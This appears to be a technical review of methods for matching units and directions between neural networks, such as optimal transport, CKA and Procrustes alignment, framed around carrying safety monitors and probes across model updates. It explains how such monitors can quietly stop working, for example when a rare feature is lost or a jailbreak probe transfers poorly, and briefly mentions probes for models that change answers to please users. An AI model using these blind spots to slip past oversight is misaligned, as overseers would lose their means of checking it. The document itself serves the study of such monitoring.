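Two VGG-11 image classifiers had accuracies of 90.3 and 90.5 percent on CIFAR-10. Averaging their weights directly gave a network with 17.0 percent accuracy, while matching their units by optimal transport before averaging gave one with 86.0 percent. For two ResNet-18s with about 93 percent accuracy each, direct averaging gave 18.5 percent and averaging after matching gave 77.0 percent. But the networks in each pair had equal widths, in which case exact transport reduces to one-to-one matching. The results are therefore evidence that matching helps, but they aren't evidence that networks split roles among units.

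Fusing networks of different sizes is a better test of that idea, and the gains were small. Singh and Jaggi fused a VGG-11 with 118 million weights into smaller versions with 32 million and 3 million. Accuracy fell from 90.7 to 86.7 percent for the 32-million version and from 89.4 to 88.4 percent for the 3-million version. After further training, the fused networks were about 0.2 percentage points more accurate than small networks given further training without fusion.

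Another of their experiments merged two networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Network A's small training set included the digit 4, while network B's contained most of the remaining data but no 4s. Nothing in B's training would have led it to develop a unit for the digit 4, so A's units could hardly all have had true counterparts in B. Transport still assigned every unit of A to something in B, and the best fused network scored 93.1 percent on a test with all ten digits, compared with 89.8 percent for A and 87.4 percent for B.

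### How a transport plan works

Let network A have n units and network B have m. Optimal transport gives each network a total mass of 1, usually divided equally, so each unit of A has mass 1/n and each unit of B has mass 1/m. A transport plan is a table T with n rows and m columns, where Tᵢⱼ is the mass moved from unit Aᵢ to unit Bⱼ. No entry can be negative, and each row must add up to 1/n and each column to 1/m, so the plan must include every unit.

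A second table, the cost matrix C, gives the cost of moving one unit of mass from Aᵢ to Bⱼ. The cost is low if the two units are similar. The best plan is the one that minimizes the total

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) compares optimal transport to shipping goods between warehouses. Each sender must ship all its stock, which it may split among several receivers, and each receiver must end up with exactly the amount it needs.

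In their version, both networks process the same inputs, and the cost is the squared distance between two units' lists of responses, aᵢ and bⱼ. The soft matching distance is

d(A, B) = √( min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² )

Shifting and rescaling each list to have mean 0 and length 1 makes the squared distance between two lists equal to 2 − 2 × their correlation. The plan that minimizes the average squared distance between partners therefore also maximizes their average correlation.

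When n = m, some optimal plan matches units one-to-one, without splitting any. Multiplying an optimal plan by n makes every row and column add up to 1. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem implies that any such table is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings. The table's cost is the same weighted average of the pairings' costs, so at least one pairing has a cost no higher than the table's.

For the previous section's three-unit example, soft matching gives the same pairs as the best one-to-one assignment, with an average correlation of 2.25/3 = 0.75. Soft matching cannot represent a split role when the two layers have the same width. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025), which also couples whole layers to one another, likewise states that equal widths give a permutation and that mixtures arise when the widths differ.

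### Two units against three

Suppose A has two units and B has three, with these costs:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every unit has a perfect counterpart. A1 responds exactly like B1 and B2, and A2 responds exactly like B3. One would expect a distance of zero, but the constraints make that impossible. A1 has a mass of 1/2, while B1 and B2 together need 2/3. The missing 1/6 has to come from A2, at a cost of 1. One of the best plans is

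| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Column total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The total transport cost is 1/6, so the soft matching distance is √(1/6), or about 0.41. The plan sends a third of A2's mass to B2, which does something else. An auditor who monitors A2 and reads the plan literally would conclude that the feature is now spread over B2 and B3, when it is only in B3.

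The plan also splits A1's mass arbitrarily. A1 is exactly as similar to B1 as to B2, but B1 gets twice as much of the mass. Swapping the columns for B1 and B2 gives a plan with the same transport cost, and so does any weighted average of the two plans. The size of an entry therefore does not measure how similar the two units are.

Giving every unit equal mass causes the problem. If A1 had a mass of 2/3 and A2 had 1/3, the full plan would have zero transport cost. Singh and Jaggi suggest weighting units by importance, for example by multiplying the mean of a unit's activations by their standard deviation. However, the right weights in this example depend on how many units of B have the same function as A1, which is what the matching is meant to determine.

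Matching each unit to its most similar partner, and letting several units share a partner, would avoid the false pair. Khosla and Williams object that a score based on this matching makes wide networks look similar to everything. In their example, X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, and Z has six units, three like X's and three like Y's. The score is 0 between X and Y but 1 between each of them and Z. Soft matching gives 0.5 for both comparisons with Z, because half of the mass must go to uncorrelated units. This score is a sensible measure of how similar two whole networks are, but an auditor with a monitor on one unit of X wants to know whether Z contains that unit, which it does in this example.

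### Leaving units unmatched

*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) relaxes the constraints. In partial matching, each row of the plan sums to at most 1/n, each column sums to at most 1/m, and the whole plan sums to a chosen fraction s between 0 and 1. Solvers usually handle this by adding dummy units and treating any mass sent to them as unmatched.

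With s = 5/6, the transport cost in the two-against-three example is zero. A1 sends its full 1/2 to B1 and B2, A2 sends 1/3 to B3, and the false pair disappears. A2's row then sums to only two-thirds of A2's mass, even though B3 matches it perfectly. So an auditor should not take a partly matched row to mean that the unit has partly lost its meaning.

Someone has to choose s. Kapoor and colleagues compute the cost for a series of evenly spaced values and look for the elbow, the point where the cost curve bends most sharply. They measure the bend with the second difference:

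cost at the next value − 2 × cost at this value + cost at the previous value

In the example, with steps of 1/6, the cost is 0 up to s = 5/6 and rises to 1/6 at s = 1. The second difference is 1/6 at s = 5/6 and 0 elsewhere, so the rule picks the right fraction.

The paper calls the elbow a heuristic and warns that it fails when the curve is smooth. The cost then rises steadily, and numerical noise can determine where the elbow appears. A typical symptom is a chosen value of s close to either end of the range. The paper also tests the method on brain scans of two people looking at the same pictures, comparing 15 pairs of visual areas. The rule kept 99 percent of the mass for seven of the pairs and only 42 percent for another. Some of the high values may be correct, but a failed elbow can also produce them. If units in two language models range gradually from very similar to unrelated, no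 value of s will separate the matched units from the rest.

Partial matching also gives up the triangle inequality, which soft matching satisfies. The inequality requires that the distance from A to C be no greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Take three releases of a model with two units each, where p, q, r and t stand for different jobs:

| Release | Units |
|---|---|
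| 1 | p and q |
| 2 | q and r |
| 3 | r and t |

With s = 1/2, releases 1 and 2 match through q and releases 2 and 3 match through r, both at zero transport cost. Releases 1 and 3 have nothing in common, so their distance is greater than zero. A developer who checks only the total transport cost of each update could see two perfect results while a monitor on q stops working. The empty row for q in the second comparison would reveal the problem. Kapoor and colleagues point to newer variants of partial transport that restore the triangle inequality, but the inequality only limits a total over many units, and one monitored unit can disappear without changing that total much.

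### What partial matching finds in practice

Kapoor and colleagues show the effect of forced pairs in a simulation. A reference network has 100 units. The first candidate contains counterparts of all 100, plus 60 units of pure noise. The second has 100 units, of which only 80 have counterparts in the reference. The first candidate shares more with the reference, so it should score higher:

| | Soft matching score | Partial matching score |
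|---|---|---|
| First candidate (100 shared units, 60 noise units) | 0.339 | 0.715 |
| Second candidate (80 shared units, 20 others) | 0.415 | 0.645 |

Soft matching picks the wrong candidate because noise units hold 60/160, or 37.5 percent, of the first candidate's mass, and the method must transport that much of the reference units' mass to them. In the second candidate, the units without counterparts hold only 20 percent of the mass. Partial matching can ignore the noise units in the first candidate and the units without counterparts in the second.

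In another simulation, two networks with 120 and 190 units had 100 true pairs between them, and the remaining units were noise. The elbow rule chose s = 90/190, which was low enough to discard the noise. Covering all the true pairs would have taken s = 100/190, so the rule also left out about a tenth of the mass that had a true match. That loss is small when comparing whole networks, but when monitoring a single unit, an empty or partly filled row may come from the choice of s rather than a change in the unit. It is therefore worth repeating the match with several values of s.

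The team also matched two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different random starts. As a benchmark, they ranked the filters by brute force, testing the removal of each one, discarding the filter whose removal most improved the soft matching score, and repeating this with the rest. Dropping the filters that partial matching left out gave almost the same scores as dropping those at the bottom of the brute-force ranking. Running soft matching once and keeping the units with the highest correlations took less computation but did poorly, so an auditor can't rely on it as a substitute. Because the benchmark is itself a soft matching score, these results show that partial matching is an efficient way to raise that score, but they are not independent evidence that the matched pairs share a meaning.

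Comparing preferred images comes closer to testing whether matched units represent the same thing. A unit's preferred image is one optimized to activate it as strongly as possible. Kapoor and colleagues generated these images for filters in the top and bottom 10 percent by matched mass. The images were nearly identical for well-matched pairs and clearly different for poorly matched ones. This is the most direct evidence that partial matching can separate real counterparts from false ones across training runs. However, it consists of sample images that people compared by eye, and a preferred image shows only what activates a unit most, not everything the unit responds to or how it affects the output.

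Matching units assumes that single units are worth comparing. Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one network's activations, which keeps the overall geometry but mixes the units. The soft matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, which would not happen if the choice of units were arbitrary. This held for networks with different random initializations, for a ResNet-20 compared with a VGG-16, and for networks trained on different datasets. Kapoor and colleagues found the same drop when they looked only at the best-matched filters of their ResNet-18s. Separately trained networks thus share individual units more than chance would predict, at least in image classifiers.

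### Smoothing the plan

Many applications use a smoothed version of transport that penalizes concentrated plans. It minimizes

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε H(T)

where H(T) is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the mass is more spread out, and ε sets the strength of the smoothing. The solution comes from the Sinkhorn algorithm. It starts with a table whose entries are exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), rescales the rows to their required totals, then does the same for the columns, and repeats these two steps until both are right.

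Smoothing can make a unit look divided when it isn't. Suppose two networks have two units each and are exact copies, with a cost of 0 for the right partner and 1 for the wrong one. By symmetry, each unit sends a share of 1/(1 + exp(−1/ε)) to its true counterpart:

| ε | Share sent to the right partner |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 52% |

Every row uses the same networks, and only ε changes. As ε grows, the costs have less effect on the plan, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) shows that in the limit they have no effect on it. An auditor who sees a monitored unit spread over several partners should therefore repeat the calculation with a smaller ε before concluding that the model has split the feature.

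Smoothing does have advantages. It always gives a single solution, as *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) notes. In the two-against-three example, a very small ε would select the plan that treats B1 and B2 equally, with 1/4 of the total mass going from A1 to each. Smoothing is also faster. Exact transport takes time roughly proportional to n³ log n for n units, so a layer ten times as wide takes more than a thousand times as long. The Sinkhorn algorithm takes roughly quadratic time, according to *Static and Dynamic Approaches to Computing Barycenters of Probability Measures on Graphs* (2026), so the wider layer takes about a hundred times as long. The difference hardly matters for small networks: Singh and Jaggi used exact transport to fuse two VGG-11s, whose layers have at most about 600 units, in 2.5 to 5 seconds.

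Whether smoothing improves fusion seems to depend on the architecture. Singh and Jaggi got slightly better results without it on simple networks that recognize handwritten digits. When they matched units by activations, accuracy was 96.2 percent without smoothing and 95.8 percent with it. *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues, 2023) reports the reverse for transformers that classify images. Fusing two models that each had about 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 gave a model with 24.5 percent accuracy using one-to-one pairs and 60.9 percent using a smoothed plan. An intermediate amount of smoothing worked best.

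Supporters of transport can take this as a sign that transformer units have no one-to-one counterparts in other networks. Imfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of smoothed plans to the complexity of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. But that advantage nearly vanished when they fused five models at once, with smoothed plans at 46.6 percent and hard ones at 43.3 percent. The hard results also varied a good deal between random samples of the data. Smoothing could help just because it averages over bad pairs, which limits the damage each one does.

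*Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothed transport to language models with different architectures. The method uses 1 − correlation as the cost, computes a plan between units for every pair of layers, and uses the plans to move weights from a large model into a smaller one. The merged models did better than the original small models on tasks in languages such as Cantonese and Thai. Two of the design choices would be risky for safety monitoring. The method changes only the units that are most active on average, so it would miss a unit that responds to one text in ten thousand. It would also assign almost the highest possible cost to matching a unit with a sign-reversed counterpart, which can occur in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, because their correlation would be near −1.

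### Matching without shared inputs

All the activation-based methods so far need both networks to process the same inputs. Gromov–Wasserstein matching does not. It compares the relations among units inside one network with the relations inside the other. If D holds the distances between A's units and D′ the distances between B's, the method looks for the plan T that minimizes

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

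with the sum running over all i, j, k and l. When the plan pairs i with k and j with l, the distance between i and j in A should be close to the distance between k and l in B. Take three units in each network:

| Network A | Distance | Network B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2 | 1 | B1 to B2 | 3 |
| A1 to A3 | 2 | B1 to B3 | 1 |
| A2 to A3 | 3 | B2 to B3 | 2 |

A1 is the unit with distances 1 and 2 to the others. In network B, only B3 has those distances, so A1 matches B3. In the same way, A2 matches B1 and A3 matches B2. The method did not directly compare any unit of A with a unit of B. This could help an auditor who has kept a record of how the old model's units related to one another but no longer has the model or the texts.

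The same idea works for matching inputs or concepts. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) used it to compare how people and language models judge the similarity of colors, without telling the algorithm which colors corresponded.

Gromov-Wasserstein matching is much harder to compute. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a nonconvex problem that is NP-hard in general, so practical algorithms may return a suboptimal plan. The basic method also must match every unit, as soft matching does. *The Unbalanced Gromov Wasserstein Distance* (Séjourné, Vialard and Peyré, 2021) developed a version that can leave some mass unmatched.

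Symmetry is a more basic problem because even a perfect search cannot overcome it. Suppose a layer contains relu(x), relu(−x) and a third unit independent of x. If every value of x is as common as its negative, the first two units are equally far from the third, so swapping them leaves every distance unchanged. Gromov–Wasserstein matching could then move a monitor from relu(x) to relu(−x), which responds to the opposite inputs, and the matching cost would still be zero.

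Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, measured how badly matching can fail, using colors instead of units. Nine hues spaced evenly around a color wheel form the same pattern after a rotation that moves each hue to the next one's place. On an artificial ring of this kind, giving the algorithm 64 times as many attempts only reduced the average error from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly spaced points, it found the right matching every time.

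They then tested 93 sets of activations from 12 vision models. They split the units of each set into two halves and tried to match the nine colors between the halves, so the correct answer was known. With the evenly spaced hues, 75 percent of the matches failed catastrophically, which roughly means most colors ended up far from where they belonged. The failure rate was 2 percent with nine colors chosen to avoid symmetry and 15 percent with colors chosen at random. Learned activations were never exactly symmetric, so near-symmetry was enough to cause the failures.

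Outside information can break such ties. *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (2023) builds prior knowledge about the correct mapping into the calculation. Xu and Kanan point out that this does not help if the prior knowledge has the same symmetry. In the relu example, the auditor would need a fact that distinguishes positive from negative x, such as each unit's response to one known input.

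### When one monitored unit becomes several

Suppose a transport plan divides a monitored unit A1 equally between B1 and B2, and the auditor has ruled out smoothing and the mass constraints as the cause. The auditor still has to decide how to combine the two new units into one alarm. The plan does not settle this, as a small example shows. A1 detects requests for help with a cyberattack. There are two ways in which the new model might have divided its job:

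| Input | A1 | Split by language: B1, B2 | Two imprecise detectors: B1, B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack request in English | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Attack request in French | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Harmless coding question | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Harmless history question | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In both cases, each new unit differs from A1 on exactly one input, so all the squared distances are 1. All the correlations with A1 are also the same, at about 0.58. Transport therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even though they need opposite rules. If the model has split the job by language, the monitor should raise an alarm when either unit is active, because requiring both would miss every attack. With two imprecise detectors, the monitor should require both units to be active, since the either-unit rule would flag both harmless questions.

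*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) addresses this problem by treating the plan as a table of probabilities. It predicts the old unit's activation from each new unit separately, using ordinary linear regression, and then averages the predictions using the plan's probabilities as weights. In this example, the average is 2/3 for both attack requests and 1/3 for both harmless questions, whichever way the model divided the job. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would work in both cases. But a monitor that kept an old threshold of 0.8 would never go off, because the averaged predictions are closer to the middle than A1's activations were. The auditor has to set a new threshold, which requires examples of the behavior.

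The auditor must also decide which partners to include. In a wide layer, a transport plan may assign a large share of a monitored unit's mass to one partner and small shares to dozens of others. Dropping the small shares could remove noise or a function the unit performs only rarely. Once the alarm combines several units with fitted weights, it monitors a direction in activation space rather than a single unit.

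## The case for comparing directions and subspaces instead of units

Most monitors, including linear probes and the features of a sparse autoencoder, read directions rather than single units. People who favor comparing directions therefore think matching units solves the wrong problem. An auditor needs a rule that turns a direction in the old model into a direction in the new one. Such a rule can exist even if no unit has a counterpart, because two models may share a subspace (all the vectors that can be made by combining a given set of directions) but divide it among their units differently.

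### A feature rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose unit A1 is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, while A2 is 1 for English and −1 for French. Network B holds the same information, rotated by 45 degrees:

B1 = (A1 − A2)/√2 and B2 = (A1 + A2)/√2

| Request | A1, A2 | B1, B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Harmful, French | 1, −1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Harmless, English | −1, 1 | −1.41, 0 |
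| Harmless, French | −1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |

No unit in B is a good replacement for A1 in a monitor that raises an alarm when A1 exceeds 0.5. On B1 the monitor would catch only the French harmful request, and on B2 only the English one. Both units have a correlation of 0.71 with A1. Soft matching does no better, because it reduces to one-to-one pairs when the widths are equal.

But B still contains all the information in A. (B1 + B2)/√2 equals A1 for every request, so a probe on B with weights (0.71, 0.71) gives the same scores as a probe on A with weights (1, 0), and the old threshold still works.

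### CKA, Procrustes alignment and fitted linear maps

Let X be a table of A's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y be the same table for B. We first subtract each column's average from its entries. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

A fitted linear map is the matrix M that minimizes ‖Y − XM‖². The usual score, R², is the share of B's variance that the map predicts. Procrustes alignment minimizes the same error but allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) fits no map at all. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks:

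CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator also equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which measure how similar each pair of inputs is in each network. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both networks. In the example, every entry of XᵀY is 2.83 or −2.83, so the numerator is 4 × 8 = 32. The denominator is √32 × √32 = 32, so CKA is exactly 1. Procrustes alignment also gives a perfect fit.

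The three methods differ in which changes to A's activations leave the result the same:

| Change to A | CKA | Procrustes, after equalizing overall size | R² of a linear map from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbering units or reversing signs | same | same | same |
| Rotation | same | same | same |
| Multiplying everything by one number | same | same | same |
| Stretching some directions more than others | differs | differs | same |

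*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that choosing a similarity measure amounts to choosing which kinds of reader matter. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore rotations but not uneven stretching. Standard random starting weights favor no direction, so training a layer on rotated inputs is as likely to produce the correspondingly rotated network as training on the original inputs is to produce the original network. Stretching does affect training, and separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions vary most.

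CKA is also directly connected to probes. Suppose someone picks a property at random, fits the best linear readout for it in each of two networks, and measures how well the two readouts agree. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA is the normalized average of this agreement over many such properties, provided that the properties are uncorrelated and equally variable and the readouts are fitted with a simple penalty on large weights. This is the best theoretical reason to think that a rotation-blind score is relevant to monitoring. But CKA is only a score, so an auditor still needs a map between the networks to move a probe from one to the other.

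### Carrying a probe across

A probe and a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior) can need different maps. Suppose the first entry of B's activations is twice A's, and the second entries are equal. A probe with weights (1, 1) on A must become (0.5, 1) on B to keep its scores, while adding (1, 1) to A's activations corresponds to adding (2, 1) to B's. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that, in general, a steering vector goes through the map from A to B, and a probe goes through the transpose of the map from B to A. The two maps are the same if the map from A to B is a rotation.

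Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between three language models on neutral text and used them to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. A transferred direction may therefore still detect a property but have less influence on behavior.

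*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested Procrustes alignment on six language models from four families, fitting each rotation on 600 unlabeled sentences. The simplest probe, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, transferred best. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that look similar, a transferred probe scored an unsafe prompt above a safe one 97 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for a probe trained on the new model. A probe for whether the model would change its answer to please the user fell from 78 to 71 percent when transferred. Much of the trouble was that the models changed their answers on different prompts, which no map can correct.

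Alpman and Altun also transferred probes through an intermediate model. These indirect transfers typically kept over 95 percent of the above-chance performance of a direct transfer, but the worst kept only 47 percent.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to transfer between models than single directions. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used linear maps to transfer probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes, but whole autoencoders needed additional training.

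### Why transformers allow rotations

The 45-degree example assumed that a network could hold its activations in rotated form. A relu layer generally cannot, because relu acts on each unit separately, so rotating before relu gives a different result from rotating after it. The residual stream is different because layers read it through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation, with only normalization between the stream and those matrices.

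Sweeney found that RMSNorm's gains block rotations unless someone folds them into the neighboring weights. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, do exactly that. The root mean square that RMSNorm divides by depends only on the vector's length. A rotation O preserves length, so without gains

RMSNorm(Oh) = O · RMSNorm(h)

The gains break this symmetry by scaling entries unequally. But multiplying by the gains g and then by a weight matrix W is the same as multiplying by W·diag(g), where diag(g) has the gains on its diagonal, so we can set the gains to 1 and replace W with W·diag(g). After that, replacing the reading weights with W·diag(g)·Oᵀ and multiplying everything written to the stream by O leaves the output unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but this step is linear, so the earlier weights can absorb it, which turns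 LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

With these extra freedoms, Theus and colleagues merged separately trained transformers. Their "learned" alignment starts from weight matching and then adjusts itself to lower the merged model's loss. The loss barriers were:

| Alignment | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Learned, residual stream only renumbered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
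| Weight matching, residual stream rotated | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

No one had previously joined separately trained transformers of these kinds with a zero or near-zero barrier. The second and fourth rows used the same training objective, so the gap between them comes from allowing rotations. But a rotation of the image models' 256 entries has 32,640 adjustable angles, and the procedure tuned them to pass the merging test, so the low barrier is weak evidence that any particular feature was matched correctly. The models were also small, with six layers each, and the two models in each pair were trained on the same task.

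### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that even rotations are too narrow. Imagine two language models that give every possible next token the same score on every input. Each computes its scores by multiplying a final hidden vector h by a matrix Λ, so Λ_B h_B = Λ_A h_A. If Λ_B has full rank, one can solve for B's vector:

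h_B = (Λ_Bᵀ Λ_B)⁻¹ Λ_Bᵀ Λ_A h_A

B's hidden vector is therefore a fixed linear function of A's. Lee and Kondor prove that this function is invertible if Λ_A also has full rank and the hidden vectors span the whole space. If the scores include constants, the hidden vectors can also differ by a constant shift, so the relation becomes affine.

Lee and Kondor conclude that, after any invertible affine change to the activations, each probe in a sound family should have a counterpart in the same family. Linear probes meet this condition because a weighted sum of A's entries is also a weighted sum of B's, plus a constant. Monitors that read one unit fail it, as the 45-degree example shows. Lee and Kondor's main theorem is that if the family also has only finitely many adjustable coefficients, it must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds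 squares and products of entries.

A degree-2 probe can be useful for safety. Suppose an alarm should go off when a model complies with a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one. Neither the prompt's risk nor the refusal is alarming alone, so the alarm depends on their combination. On this task, a linear combination of risk and refusal scores reached an AUROC of 0.906 and a degree-2 combination reached 0.976. (AUROC is the chance that a positive example outscores a negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.)

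Limiting a probe to a few products of coordinates breaks the guarantee. In the 45-degree example, the product A1·A2 becomes (B2² − B1²)/2, so a probe whose only term is B1·B2 cannot represent the feature. In a 64-dimensional test, the scores of complete quadratic probes matched to within about 10⁻¹¹ before and after a change of coordinates, but a probe that kept its original 50 terms predicted far worse than a constant.

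The theorem guarantees that a counterpart exists in the family, but it does not find it. The exact argument also covers only the final layer, whereas the monitors described earlier read layers nearer the middle. Lee and Kondor's practical method aligns only the directions that a bank of existing probes can read, using unlabeled text. Moving 11 probes from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, they got mixed results:

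| Probe | On Qwen | Moved to Mistral | Random-weight control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

Jailbreaking, the use of prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, is the most safety-relevant of the three, and its probe lost most of its usefulness.

### When agreement is misleading

Critics of this approach object that a flexible enough map can create the agreement it is supposed to measure. With 600 sentences and 2,560 entries per vector, an unrestricted linear map can typically reproduce B's activations on those sentences perfectly, even if someone replaces them with random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a score that never changes under invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many units as there are inputs,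 barring degenerate cases.

Testing on new inputs exposes this kind of false fit, and so does a random-weight control like Lee and Kondor's. Restricting the map, for example to a rotation, also helps. A rotation preserves the distances between inputs, so it cannot make arbitrary data match. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible maps fitted their neutral sentences better, even when there were 20,000, but transferred probes worse because they shrank some directions more than others. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models trained separately on different languages. A rotation raised the share of items matched to their counterparts in the other language from 0.2 to 88.7 percent. More flexible maps had smaller errors but found fewer counterparts.

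A more serious problem for safety is that a score for the whole layer can hide the loss of one rare feature. Suppose A has two uncorrelated units, a common feature with variance 1 and a rare one with variance 0.01. B keeps the common feature and loses the rare one completely. The scores barely move:

| Measure | Score after losing the rare feature |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99995 |
| Procrustes (correlation after the best rotation) | 0.995 |
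| Linear map predicting A from B (R²) | 0.990 |

CKA is the least sensitive because it weights each direction by its squared variance. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived this dependence in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They also adjusted random data until its CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. In one dataset, the adjusted data still carried less information about the monkeys' task than the recordings did.

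The effect is large in language models too. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with those along which its activations varied least. They measured how many they could delete before the layer differed from the original by more than two training runs normally differ from each other. Measured by CKA, this took 97 percent of the directions, and a sentiment probe's accuracy had already fallen from 80 to 63 percent. Measured by Procrustes distance, it took about 85 percent, with accuracy at 70 percent.

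Harvey and colleagues' result explains why, since agreement averaged over all possible properties is a poor guide to agreement on any one of them. Their framework also lets an auditor compute agreement for the monitored property alone, or for the property on which the two networks agree least. The first option requires labeled examples of the monitored behavior.

The map can also miss a rare feature. Alpman and Altun fitted their rotations on 600 sentences, so the rotations cover at most 599 directions, while the models have at least 2,560. Any part of a probe outside the covered directions is lost in the transfer. In their tests, the share of a probe inside the best-covered directions did not predict how well the probe transferred, but those tasks were not about behavior that ordinary text almost never triggers.

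Symmetries in the chosen inputs can cause the opposite error, making equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four relu neurons that encode directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. When the test inputs are those same four directions, each input activates one neuron at strength 1. If all the preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons at 0.71 instead. A linear readout recovers every direction perfectly in both cases, yet CKA between the two sets of activations is only 0.82.

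The same thing happened in 1,000 small networks trained to reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten character. The further apart two networks' preferred angles were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. Those angles were almost unrelated to how well a network reconstructed the images, so a low CKA doesn't prove that a monitored feature has gone. The effect on CKA fades when many neurons cover the circle densely, and the networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike.

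### Do individual axes matter?

Defenders of unit matching reply that the axes of trained networks are not arbitrary. If they were, any rotation of a layer would describe it as well as the original axes do, and *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) notes that a single neuron would then carry no significant information. Khosla and Williams call the idea that the axes are arbitrary the arbitrary basis hypothesis. Their finding that rotating one network lowers its soft matching score with another is evidence against it. CKA and Procrustes distance cannot detect this effect because rotation does not change them.

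*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured how well the units of image classifiers matched human concepts. Randomly rotating a layer made its units much less interpretable, although the layer still contained the same information. For most concepts, the best unit in the original layer was a better detector than the best unit in the rotated layer. This suggests that training aligns some features with individual units, so an auditor has reason to look for them there.

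Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared the measures directly. They took 35 image models and asked how well each measure separated families that differ in architecture or training method. The separation score d′ is the gap between the average similarity within families and between them, divided by the typical spread:

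| Measure | Map it fits | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | none | 3.95 |
| CKA | none | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | soft pairing of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear map | any linear map | 2.09 |

Among the measures that fit a map between models, those with more flexible maps separate the model families less well, which is consistent with the claim that rotations discard useful information about axes. But RSA, which compares how dissimilar each model makes pairs of inputs, scored highest, and CKA came next. Rotation changes neither score, so a measure does not need the axes to tell these families apart. An auditor also may not want the measure that separates families best, because features that all families share make them harder to separate, and a monitor could follow that kind of feature from one model to another.

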